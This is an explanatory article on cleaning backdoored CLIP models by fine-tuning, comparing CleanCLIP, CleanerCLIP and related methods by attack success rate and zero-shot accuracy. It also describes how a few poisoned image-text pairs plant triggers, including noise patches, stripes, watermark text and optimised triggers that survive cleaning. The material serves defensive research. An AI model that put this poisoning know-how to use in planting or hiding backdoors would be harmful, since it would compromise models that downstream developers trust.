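# The trade-off between backdoor removal and zero-shot accuracy when cleaning CLIP models

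## How CLIP backdoors are removed by fine-tuning, and how success and damage are measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) models are neural networks that score how well a text fits an image. OpenAI published the first ones in 2021. Developers download them to classify pictures, search image collections and serve as the visual part of larger vision-language models. The training data are captioned images from the web, 400 million of them for OpenAI's own models, and nobody reviews them one by one. An attacker can plant a backdoor by getting a few altered image-text pairs into the training data, or by altering a finished model and putting it back online. The backdoored model handles ordinary images normally, but it matches any image containing a hidden pattern, called the trigger, to a class or caption the attacker chose, called the target label.

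The owner of a backdoored CLIP model can try to clean it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a small set of trusted image-text pairs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) estimate in *Perturb and Recover* that this costs 100 to 1,000 times less than training a new model. Strong fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor but also damages the model's ordinary ability. The owner can usually measure that damage but not how much of the backdoor remains.

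### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length, so a program can compare the two directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

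Training works on batches of N image-text pairs. A batch allows N × N combinations of image and caption, of which only N are real pairs. The contrastive loss is low when the real pairs have high similarity and the wrong combinations have low similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/t)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_k,v_k\rangle/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/t)}\right)$$

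Here u_j is the embedding of the j-th image and v_j that of its caption, both scaled to length one, so the angle brackets give their cosine similarity. The temperature t, which the model learns during training, sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The first sum is for picking each image's caption from the N captions in the batch, and the second is for picking each caption's image from the N images.

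Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs and t is 0.07, the starting value that Radford and colleagues used. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, the fraction in the first sum is about 0.95 and adds almost nothing to the loss. If the two similarities are swapped, the fraction falls to 0.05 and the loss term rises to about 2.9. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce such terms.

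A trained CLIP model can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model assigns each image to the class whose caption is most similar to it. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, write 80 such captions per class and average their embeddings. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In image-text retrieval, the model instead ranks a pool of captions by similarity to an image. Singh and colleagues test this on 5,000 examples from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and look at the top five captions.

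### How a few poisoned pairs plant a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to attack models like CLIP. They added a small patch to some training images and paired those images with captions naming the target. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded about half the time. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, used 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, and their model classified 95% of test images containing the trigger as the target label, "banana". Both attacks poisoned at most 0.01% of the data, but their results are not directly comparable because the two groups trained for different lengths of time and chose their captions differently.

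The model learns the backdoor through the ordinary contrastive loss. Poisoned images vary in content, but each contains the trigger and is paired with a caption about the target. The model can therefore lower its loss on these pairs by associating the trigger with the caption and ignoring the rest of the image. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect on 500 ImageNet images and their triggered copies, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. The average distance between an image and its triggered copy was 0.4 in a model trained on clean data and 1.62 in the poisoned model, where the triggered copies formed a separate cluster.

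Triggers come in several families:

- BadNet: a small patch of random noise on the image.
- Blended: faint noise over the whole image.
- WaNet: a slight warp that is hard to see.
- Label-consistent: a patch on images whose captions already name the target, so that every caption still fits its picture.
- Structured patterns: stripes, triangles or watermark-like text in place of noise, which Singh and colleagues introduced to test cleaning methods that rely on distorting images.
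- Optimised triggers: patterns that the attacker computes against the model itself. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, designed theirs so that triggered images resemble real images of the target, which leaves clean fine-tuning less to correct.

Attackers have kept working on that last family. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trigger that still worked on more than 99.9% of images after nineteen defences. A repair that works against a noise patch may therefore fail against a newer trigger.

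### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Cleaned models are evaluated on clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and here it is almost always measured zero-shot on ImageNet. ASR is the share of triggered images that the model assigns the target label.

Suppose a poisoned model classifies 580 of 1,000 test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 58%. The tester then adds the trigger to the same images, and the model labels 950 of them "banana", so its attack success rate (ASR) is 95%. After cleaning, the model classifies 530 of the original images correctly and labels 100 of the triggered ones "banana". Clean accuracy has fallen from 58% to 53%, and ASR from 95% to 10%.

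Papers count successful attacks slightly differently. Bansal and colleagues exclude images of bananas, the target class, from the attack success rate (ASR), while Verma and colleagues add the trigger to every image in the ImageNet validation set. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, this changes the ASR by at most about 0.1 percentage points. For retrieval, Singh and colleagues count an attack as successful if a caption about the target appears in the top five results.

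A model with a low ASR may still give triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target. A model with random weights would have both an ASR and a clean accuracy near zero, so neither number is of much use alone. Researchers report both even for defences that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as the one in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), which edits suspicious parts of the image. Researchers have no shared rule for when a model counts as clean. Verma and colleagues require an ASR of 5% or less.

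### CleanCLIP's loss

One could also look for the poisoned pairs before training. Bansal and colleagues adapted a filter called Anti-Backdoor Learning for this purpose. It found about 65% of 1,500 BadNet pairs and 3 of 1,500 label-consistent ones, and the backdoors survived. Their own method, CleanCLIP, accepts that the model is already poisoned and fine-tunes it with a sum of two losses:

$$\text{total loss} = \lambda_1 \times \text{contrastive loss} + \lambda_2 \times \text{self-supervised loss}$$

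The first term is the contrastive loss from CLIP's original training, now on trusted pairs. Its job is to keep images and captions aligned, and with them the model's zero-shot ability. The second term is a self-supervised loss, which compares images only with images and texts only with texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j,\tilde{u}_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j,\tilde{u}_k\rangle/t)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_j,\tilde{v}_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_j,\tilde{v}_k\rangle/t)}\right)$$

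The tilde marks an altered copy, either an automatically distorted image or a slightly reworded caption. The loss pulls each image towards its own altered copy and away from the altered copies of other images, and does the same for captions. The image half of the loss uses no captions. This is meant to make the image encoder place images by what they show again, and to weaken the link between the trigger and the target caption. Both multipliers are 1 by default. Researchers mostly keep λ1 at 1 and vary λ2, the loss weight, which is written as λ in later work.

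Bansal and colleagues tested each term separately on a small CLIP model with a BadNet backdoor:

| Loss during fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (poisoned model) | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Contrastive loss only | 18.49% | 99.8% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 13.05% | 0.9% |
| Both, with equal weight | 18.10% | 10.46% |

Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy but left the backdoor in place, while the self-supervised loss alone removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by almost a third. These results fit the intended role of each loss, although Singh and colleagues dispute that the self-supervised loss removes the backdoor when the trigger is a structured pattern.

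An owner with labelled images can instead fine-tune the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. When Bansal and colleagues did this with ImageNet labels, the ASR fell to about zero even with 5,000 images. Clean accuracy was 13% with 5,000 images and 41% with 50,000. These accuracies cover only the 1,000 classes in the labels, so they do not show how well the encoder still works with free text, the main reason to use CLIP.

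### The settings of a cleaning run

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The batch size is the number of pairs used in each update, and under a contrastive loss it also determines how many wrong captions compete with the right one. An epoch is one pass through all the trusted pairs. The schedule sets how the learning rate changes during the run, typically a short rise followed by a slow decline. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in the run.

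CleanCLIP's default run trains on 100,000 pairs for ten epochs in batches of 64, or roughly 15,600 updates, with a learning rate that starts at 0.00001. Any checkpoint could be used as the final model, so Verma and colleagues measure clean accuracy and ASR after each epoch. A run of 20 epochs therefore gives 20 candidate models.

### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, a researcher cleans the same poisoned model many times with different settings and plots each result, with ASR on the x-axis and clean accuracy on the y-axis. The poisoned model is at the top right because it is accurate and its backdoor is intact. An ideal cleaning would move it to the top left. The researcher drops any point for which another setting gave both higher accuracy and lower ASR, then connects the rest. The resulting curve shows the best clean accuracy reachable at each ASR.

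Reading the curve from right to left shows how much accuracy is lost with each further cut in ASR. In the four rows of the table above, for example, cutting the ASR from 99.94% to 10.46% lowered accuracy by about one point, and cutting it further to 0.9% lowered accuracy by another five. Those rows come from different losses on one model with one trigger, so the numbers will not carry over to other cases, but it is worth checking any sweep of settings for a similarly steep drop in accuracy at the lowest ASRs.

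The curve also helps compare two cleaning methods. If one method gives higher accuracy and the other a lower ASR, a single result from each doesn't show which is better. Singh and colleagues adjust their method until its clean accuracy roughly equals CleanCLIP's on one poisoned model, then compare ASR. Verma and colleagues hold the ASR at 5% or below and compare accuracy.

### Percentage points and relative losses

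Published figures for damage and repair can mislead because researchers report some changes in percentage points and others relative to the starting value. In one experiment by Verma and colleagues, accuracy fell from 23.86% to 13.05%. They describe this as a 45% drop, because the loss of 10.81 percentage points is 45% of the starting accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *InverTune* that their method reduced ASR by 97.87%, but this figure is in percentage points, since ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49%.

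The same drop in accuracy is a larger relative loss for a model that starts lower. Three points are 5% of the accuracy of a model that starts at 60%, and 16% of that of a model that starts at 19%. The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Bansal and colleagues describe a drop from 59.6% to 57% after cleaning OpenAI's CLIP, using the accuracy before poisoning as the baseline. The poisoned model had an accuracy of 58.4%, so the cleaning itself lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

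### What the defender knows

The defender, who cleans the model, has its weights and some trusted image-text pairs, and can measure clean accuracy at any time. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender has neither the original training data nor the poisoned data and does not know the target. In the studies of cleaning, the defender does not know the trigger either, and so cannot make triggered images to measure the attack success rate (ASR).

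Guessing the target is also hard because CLIP accepts any text, as Sun and colleagues point out, whereas an ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels that the defender could go through. The defender may not know whether there is a backdoor at all. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy in any of the models they poisoned, so a normal ImageNet score doesn't show that a model is clean.

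The trusted pairs are the defender's main resource, and both their number and their quality matter. Bansal and colleagues mostly used 100,000 pairs. With only 10,000, the BadNet trigger's ASR after cleaning was 53% instead of about 10%, while the WaNet trigger almost stopped working with either number. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 pairs, 1/1600 of the data used to train OpenAI's models. Verma and colleagues found that even five poisoned pairs among 100,000 severely weakened CleanCLIP.

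Cleaning with pairs from a different source may reduce accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues used captions from COCO or SBU Captions, another public collection, average clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%. They attribute the drop to the change of data, but those runs also used a learning rate fifty times the default and a higher loss weight, either of which could have contributed.

Because researchers planted the backdoor themselves, they can compute the true ASR of every checkpoint and pick the best one afterwards. Results chosen this way show what a method can achieve, but a defender who has to choose a checkpoint without knowing its ASR should expect to do worse.

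### Small models and OpenAI's CLIP

Researchers test cleaning methods on two kinds of poisoned model. Some train a small CLIP model from scratch on data that contain poisoned pairs. Others take OpenAI's pretrained model and poison it by fine-tuning.

| Experiments | How the backdoor got in | Clean accuracy before cleaning | ASR before cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, small model | Training on 3 million pairs, 1,500 poisoned | About 19% | 84% to 99.9% |
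| Verma and colleagues, small model | Training on 3 or 6 million pairs, 1,500 or 3,000 poisoned | 16% to 24% | Above 99% |
| Bansal and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP | Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 poisoned | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| Verma and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP | Fine-tuning on 6 million pairs, 3,000 poisoned | About 60% | 90% to 99% |
| Singh and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP | Fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 poisoned | 57% to 60% | Mostly above 85% |

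The small models let researchers study a backdoor present from the start of training, but few people would use a model that misclassifies four out of five ImageNet images. The poisoned copies of OpenAI's CLIP are closer to what a developer might download.

Results from small CLIP models are not a safe guide to results from OpenAI's CLIP, or vice versa. Bansal and colleagues trained their small model on Conceptual Captions, a public collection of web images, and by default cleaned it by fine-tuning on an unpoisoned part of the same collection, so the model mostly saw familiar material again. OpenAI's CLIP learned from a far larger and more varied set, and further training on a narrow sample can overwrite some of what it learned. This probably partly explains why Verma and colleagues, who cleaned both kinds of model after poisoning them with the plain contrastive loss, found that OpenAI's CLIP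 lost accuracy and the small model did not.

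## The weight of CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss: two experiments that disagree

The most obvious way to strengthen CleanCLIP is to raise λ, the weight on its self-supervised loss. Bansal and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 8, which weakened the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues raised it to as much as 1,000, and the model lost accuracy but the backdoor remained. The two groups used different triggers, models and poisoning methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

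### Why the two losses pull in opposite directions

The trusted pairs contain no triggers, so neither loss acts on the backdoor directly. Because a poisoned model already matches ordinary images to their captions well, its contrastive loss on trusted pairs starts low. Fine-tuning with that loss alone changes the model little and leaves the link between trigger and target in place.

Nothing in the self-supervised loss keeps an image near its caption. Suppose that fine-tuning rotated every image embedding in the same way and left the caption embeddings where they were. For any rotation R,

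$$\langle Ru_j, R\tilde{u}_k\rangle = \langle u_j, \tilde{u}_k\rangle, \quad\text{but in general}\quad \langle Ru_j, v_k\rangle \neq \langle u_j, v_k\rangle$$

The self-supervised loss would not change, but images would no longer match their captions and zero-shot accuracy could collapse. Only the contrastive loss penalises this kind of drift.

The results for the BadNet patch in the previous section recur with the other three triggers that Bansal and colleagues tested. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

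| Trigger | No fine-tuning | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | Both, with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 18.33 / 99.45 | 17.83 / 99.0 | 11.09 / 0.5 | 18.14 / 9.8 |
| WaNet | 18.83 / 99.17 | 17.87 / 98.0 | 12.79 / 0.02 | 18.69 / 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 / 83.58 | 18.43 / 70.12 | 13.43 / 0.9 | 18.99 / 11.08 |

The self-supervised loss alone cost six to seven points of accuracy, and both losses together cost less than one.

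A low ASR can mean that the image encoder has stopped reacting to the trigger, but it can also mean that the model has become worse at matching images with captions in general, including triggered images with "banana". Bansal and colleagues think that in the runs with the self-supervised loss alone, the model lost the backdoor along with its learned match between images and captions.

There is better evidence that the combined loss changed the encoder itself. The average distance between an image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a model that never saw poisoned data. A simple classifier trained on the BadNet model's image embeddings, without captions, gave the target label to 89.81% of triggered images. With the same encoder after CleanCLIP, the classifier did so for 3.73%, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 40%.

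The self-supervised loss does not reliably prevent a backdoor from forming. When Bansal and colleagues trained on poisoned data with both losses from the start, the ASR was between 88% and 99% for three of the four triggers, probably because the contrastive loss rewards the link between trigger and target as long as poisoned pairs remain in the data.

### A noise trigger: ASR falls as the weight rises

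Bansal and colleagues tested λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and left CleanCLIP's other settings at their defaults. They used their small CLIP, whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. The backdoor used the Blended trigger, which mixes 80% of the original image with 20% random noise.

The ASR fell with each increase in λ, and clean accuracy barely changed. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a defender with little trusted data can use a higher weight to remove more of the backdoor without losing accuracy.

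Raising λ to 8 also lowered ASR on the BadNet patch in their experiments, but the evidence is less clear. They trained one model on only 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, a larger share than usual. Cleaning it at λ = 1 left an ASR of 24.66%, while cleaning at λ = 8 left 14%, with no loss of accuracy. For the standard model, trained on 3 million pairs, they report 10.46% at λ = 1 and 7.7% at λ = 8. But they also list the 7.7% among results described as using a weight of 1, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

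Small differences in these experiments deserve some caution, because the ASR for the Blended trigger at λ = 1 is 9.8% in one table and 7.2% in another, apparently for the same settings.

The sweep also stopped before any trade-off appeared. As λ grows, the contrastive loss matters less, and the run approaches fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone, which left accuracy at 11.09% for the Blended trigger. Accuracy must therefore start falling somewhere above λ = 8.

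### A striped patch: the backdoor survives a weight of 1,000

Singh and colleagues tested weights well beyond that point. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP, also with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using a patch of one-pixel stripes instead of the usual noise. The poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 57.6% and an ASR of 99.8%. CleanCLIP at λ = 1 lowered the accuracy to 53.0% and the ASR to 62.3%. They then raised λ in steps up to 1,000. Accuracy fell at the very large weights, while the ASR stayed roughly constant.

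| | Noise overlay | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small CLIP, trained on 3 million pairs | OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs |
| How the backdoor got in | Original training, 1,500 poisoned pairs | Fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 poisoned |
| Trusted pairs for cleaning | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Epochs and batch size | 10 epochs, batches of 64 | 5 epochs, batches of 256 |
| Number of updates | About 15,600 | About 4,900 |
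| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Values of λ | 0.5 to 8 | Up to 1,000 |
| ASR as λ rose | Fell steadily | Roughly constant |
| Clean accuracy as λ rose | Almost unchanged | Fell at very large values |

The weight λ changes the direction of the updates by setting how much each of the two losses contributes. The length of the updates depends mainly on the learning rate, because CleanCLIP uses the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the entire loss by a constant therefore hardly changes the updates, and a λ of 1,000 does not move the model's parameters a thousand times as far as a λ of 1.

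At λ = 1,000, the contrastive loss has about 0.1% of the total weight, so the run uses almost only the self-supervised loss. In the small CLIP model, that loss alone brought the attack success rate of all four backdoors below 1%, but in OpenAI's CLIP, nearly the same loss left a striped-patch backdoor working. The two experiments disagree most clearly at this weight, because the range of weights tested can't explain the different results.

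Singh and colleagues conclude that whatever cleaning CleanCLIP achieves comes from the learning rate, not the self-supervised loss. They repeat the sweep and this conclusion in the version of their paper published in 2026 in the Findings of CVPR, a computer vision conference.

### Do the distortions have to resemble the trigger?

Singh and colleagues base their explanation on the altered copies in the self-supervised loss, which CleanCLIP makes with AutoAugment, a collection of strong image distortions. By matching images to these copies, the encoder learns to ignore whatever the distortion changed. If a distortion resembles the trigger, the encoder learns to ignore the trigger too, even though no trusted image contains it. Singh and colleagues say the distortions probably include random noise and so cover the noise triggers, but none of them looks like stripes, triangles or a watermark.

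One detail of this explanation is doubtful, because PyTorch's AutoAugment, which Bansal and colleagues used, rotates, shears, inverts and recolours images but has no operation that adds random noise. A looser version could still hold if these distortions make the encoder less sensitive to fine noise than to regular patterns. Neither group tested this directly.

Singh and colleagues did test the main idea, by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions. They cleaned two models, one with faint stripes over the whole image as its trigger and one with the red word "Watermarked":

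| Trigger | Stripes among the distortions | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped overlay | No | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| Striped overlay | Yes | 53.3% | 0.1% |
| Watermark text | No | 53.3% | 42.4% |
| Watermark text | Yes | 52.9% | 34.6% |

The striped backdoor disappeared without any drop in accuracy. This shows that the self-supervised loss can remove a backdoor from OpenAI's CLIP when its distortions match the trigger, so the claim that CleanCLIP's loss does not remove backdoors is too broad.

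The watermark backdoor mostly survived. Its ASR fell by 7.8 points, and some of that drop may be chance. When Singh and colleagues ran their own cleaning method, Perturb and Recover, three times against a striped-patch backdoor, the ASR had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. A defender who guesses one pattern correctly gets little protection against another, and the attacker can choose any pattern.

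### Trigger, model or way of poisoning

Comparing the two sweeps directly cannot settle why they disagree, since almost everything differs between them. Singh and colleagues also ran CleanCLIP at λ = 1 on several triggers in otherwise identical models, which isolates the effect of the trigger much better. They did this with the ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP and with ViT-B/32, a version whose image encoder is a transformer that reads the picture as a grid of squares. The table gives the ASR before and after cleaning:

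| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% → 14.5% | 89.9% → 6.4% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% → 62.3% | 99.1% → 86.8% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% → 19.5% | 50.9% → 0.1% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% → 61.8% | 99.8% → 15.2% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% → 48.7% | 99.7% → 91.4% |
| Watermark text | 95.6% → 42.4% | 99.8% → 62.9% |

In the ResNet-50 model, both noise triggers ended below 20% and all four structured ones above 40%. The trigger's pattern affects how well CleanCLIP works. Visibility does not explain the gap, because the striped overlay makes up only 3% of the mixed image, while the noise overlay makes up 20%.

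On ViT-B/32, the striped overlay fell to 15.2% even though the distortions included no stripes, while the triangles hardly weakened. Resemblance to the distortions cannot be the whole explanation if the same overlay is hard to remove from one encoder and fairly easy to remove from another.

Model size and the way the model was poisoned are weaker explanations for why the self-supervised loss would stop working. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, also poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP by fine-tuning, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. They then cleaned it with the contrastive loss alone and with CleanCLIP, at the same learning rate. For the BadNet noise patch, the contrastive loss alone left an ASR of 62.14% and CleanCLIP left 1.88%. For the Blended noise overlay, the figures were 40.45% and 13.29%. Adding the self-supervised loss lowered accuracy by about two points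 in both cases. So the self-supervised loss does help against noise triggers in a large model poisoned by fine-tuning.

The result was different for SIG, a trigger that lays a smooth wave pattern over the image. The contrastive loss alone brought the ASR to 7.71%, and CleanCLIP ended slightly higher, at 10.06%. This only weakly supports the idea that the self-supervised loss does little against regular patterns, because the ASR was already low without it.

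How well the contrastive loss alone removes a backdoor seems to depend on the model and the poisoning. With the WaNet warp, it left an ASR of 98% in Bansal and colleagues' small model and 0.57% in Xun and colleagues' model. Part of that difference may come from the length of the cleaning run, since Xun and colleagues made roughly 78,000 updates, about five times as many as Bansal and colleagues.

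Together, these results suggest that the two experiments disagree mainly because they used different triggers. Sweeping λ on a noise trigger and a striped trigger in the same model would settle the question, but none of these papers does this.

### CleanerCLIP: changing the captions

Xun and colleagues take a different route to a stronger CleanCLIP. They keep its whole loss and add another that compares images with edited captions:

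$$\text{total loss} = \alpha \times \text{CleanCLIP loss} + \beta \times \text{edited-caption loss}$$

Xun and colleagues' method, CleanerCLIP, takes a small random selection of trusted pairs and generates two short versions of each caption, one correct and one false. For "a small dog chases a red ball", these might be "dog chases ball" and "dog chases lamp". The false version changes the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, using replacements from lists that the researchers compiled with ChatGPT and the dictionary database WordNet. The added loss pulls the image towards the correct version and away from the false one. CleanCLIP also rewords captions but mostly keeps their meaning, and Xun and colleagues consider this too mild to break the link between a trigger and its target caption.

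Their results, again as clean accuracy and ASR in percent, include SSBA, an invisible trigger that differs from image to image:

| Trigger | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 52.62 / 1.88 | 52.64 / 0.45 |
| Blended | 52.68 / 13.29 | 52.61 / 12.84 |
| SIG | 52.17 / 10.06 | 52.36 / 1.41 |
| WaNet | 52.74 / 0.53 | 52.61 / 0.15 |
| SSBA | 55.02 / 3.87 | 54.91 / 1.06 |
| BadCLIP | 52.61 / 69.87 | 51.29 / 17.85 |

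The gain is large for BadCLIP, whose optimised trigger makes images resemble the target, and close to zero for Blended. Some of the BadCLIP gain may be due to poor settings for CleanCLIP. Using other settings, Singh and colleagues reduced a BadCLIP model's ASR to 40.1% with CleanCLIP, at 53.8% accuracy.

Xun and colleagues also edited 3,000 captions per epoch against BadCLIP and 1,000 against the other triggers, but a real defender could not choose the number this way without knowing the attack. This matters little in practice, because a defender who always used 3,000 would lose little accuracy. In the BadCLIP runs, accuracy was 51.53% with 50 edited captions and 51.29% with 3,000. More importantly, they did not test the striped patch or the watermark text, so it is unknown whether edited captions help where raising λ did not.

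The new loss has its own weight. In Xun and colleagues' tests, a higher β relative to α lowered the ASR further, much as a higher λ did in the first sweep. The defender therefore has to choose another setting without seeing the ASR.

### What λ can and cannot control

The loss weight λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to ignore CleanCLIP's distortions, relative to how strongly it is trained to match images with captions. The distortions determine which patterns the encoder learns to ignore. Raising λ can therefore remove a backdoor that the distortions already weaken, but it cannot be relied on against one that they don't affect. The model's original training also matters. Verma and colleagues found that even extensive tuning did not make CleanCLIP effective on models trained with stronger objectives than the plain contrastive loss.

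A defender cannot use clean accuracy to tell these cases apart. After CleanCLIP at λ = 1, Singh and colleagues' six ResNet-50 models in the trigger comparison all had accuracies between 52.9% and 53.4%, but their ASRs ranged from 14.5% to 62.3%. A drop in accuracy at a higher λ doesn't mean that the backdoor is going away either, since the striped patch kept working as accuracy fell. Raising λ moderately, up to about 8, barely lowered accuracy in the small models. For OpenAI's CLIP, very large weights are a poor choice, because they are certain to lower accuracy and their benefit depends on a trigger the defender has never seen.

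## Learning rate, epochs and batch size when cleaning OpenAI's CLIP

When Singh and colleagues tripled CleanCLIP's learning rate, the ASR for the striped patch after cleaning fell from 89.1% to 16.8%, a reduction that raising λ did not achieve. Clean accuracy also fell by almost six points. The sweep has just five runs, and they ran it only to find reasonable settings for CleanCLIP before comparing it with their own method. But it measures the trade-off on OpenAI's CLIP and shows the effects of the learning rate, the number of epochs and the batch size separately.

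### Five cleaning runs on one poisoned model

The model is the ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP from the previous section. Singh and colleagues planted its striped-patch backdoor by fine-tuning for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, in batches of 256. They then ran CleanCLIP at λ = 1 on 250,000 trusted pairs. The reference run is the one already reported, and each of the other four changes one setting:

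| Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | | | | 57.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 256 | 4,900 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.00002 (reference) | 5 | 256 | 4,900 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 5 | 256 | 4,900 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 512 | 2,400 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| 0.00002 | 10 | 256 | 9,800 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

The number of updates is the number of pairs divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs, rounded to the nearest hundred. Four of the five runs lie on the trade-off curve. The ten-epoch run does not, because the run at 0.00003 had slightly higher accuracy and a lower ASR.

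### How much ASR each point of accuracy buys

Going up through the three learning rates, with everything else fixed, gives the price of each further cut:

| Change in learning rate | Accuracy lost | ASR removed | ASR removed per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning to 0.00001 | 2.1 points | 10.7 points | 5.1 points |
| 0.00001 to 0.00002 | 2.5 points | 26.8 points | 10.7 points |
| 0.00002 to 0.00003 | 3.2 points | 45.5 points | 14.2 points |

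With the striped patch, each increase in the learning rate reduced accuracy more than the one before, but it also removed a larger share of the backdoor for every point of accuracy lost. A defender unwilling to lose more than about two points of accuracy would pick 0.00001, CleanCLIP's default rate, and would keep a backdoor that works on nine images out of ten. The small CLIP model with a noise patch showed the opposite pattern. Most of the ASR disappeared with a loss of about one point of accuracy, while removing the last ten points of ASR lowered accuracy by five points.

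The amount of ASR removed per point of accuracy lost cannot keep improving, because only 16.8 points of ASR are left at a learning rate of 0.00003. If another increase in the rate lowered accuracy by 3.2 points again, it could remove at most about 5 points of ASR per point of accuracy. Singh and colleagues did not test higher rates, so the accuracy lost by removing this backdoor completely with CleanCLIP is unknown. None of the five runs reached the ASR of 5% or less that Verma and colleagues require.

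Singh and colleagues chose the reference run because it lowered the ASR while keeping accuracy fairly high, and they used its settings for CleanCLIP against nearly all their other backdoors. They knew the ASR when they chose, at least for the striped patch, and they had to judge how much accuracy to give up for a cleaner model. Their CleanCLIP results on the six triggers in the previous section therefore each show one point on the trade-off between ASR and accuracy. A learning rate of 0.00003 would probably have weakened those backdoors further, but lowered accuracy by a few more points.

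### Larger updates or more updates

A defender can strengthen a cleaning run by making each update larger or by making more updates. Five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00003 and ten epochs at 0.00002 ended with practically the same accuracy, 49.8% and 49.7%. But the run with the higher rate left an ASR of 16.8%, compared with 33.0% for the longer run, and needed half the computation.

CleanCLIP's learning rate follows a cosine curve down towards zero over the whole run, so doubling the number of epochs also keeps the rate high for longer. After five epochs, the rate is still about half its peak in a ten-epoch run but near zero in a five-epoch run.

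Doubling the batch size to 512 had much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. It halved the number of updates in the five epochs, and the model ended at 54.6% accuracy and 79.3% ASR. Linear interpolation between the results for learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00002 gives an ASR of about 79.5% at the same accuracy. With the larger batch, each image is also compared with twice as many wrong captions, but this did not visibly improve the trade-off.

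A rough calculation may explain why larger updates did more than extra ones. With AdamW, the learning rate η mainly sets the length of each update. Over T updates, the distance a weight travels depends on whether the updates agree:

$$\text{distance} \propto \eta\,T \;\;\text{(all in one direction)} \qquad\qquad \text{distance} \propto \eta\sqrt{T} \;\;\text{(in random directions)}$$

The next table gives both estimates for the five runs, with the gentlest run set to 1:

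| Run | η × T | η × √T | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001, 5 epochs, batches of 256 | 1 | 1 | 89.1% |
| 0.00002, 5 epochs, batches of 512 | 1 | 1.4 | 79.3% |
| 0.00002, 5 epochs, batches of 256 | 2 | 2 | 62.3% |
| 0.00002, 10 epochs, batches of 256 | 4 | 2.8 | 33.0% |
| 0.00003, 5 epochs, batches of 256 | 3 | 3 | 16.8% |

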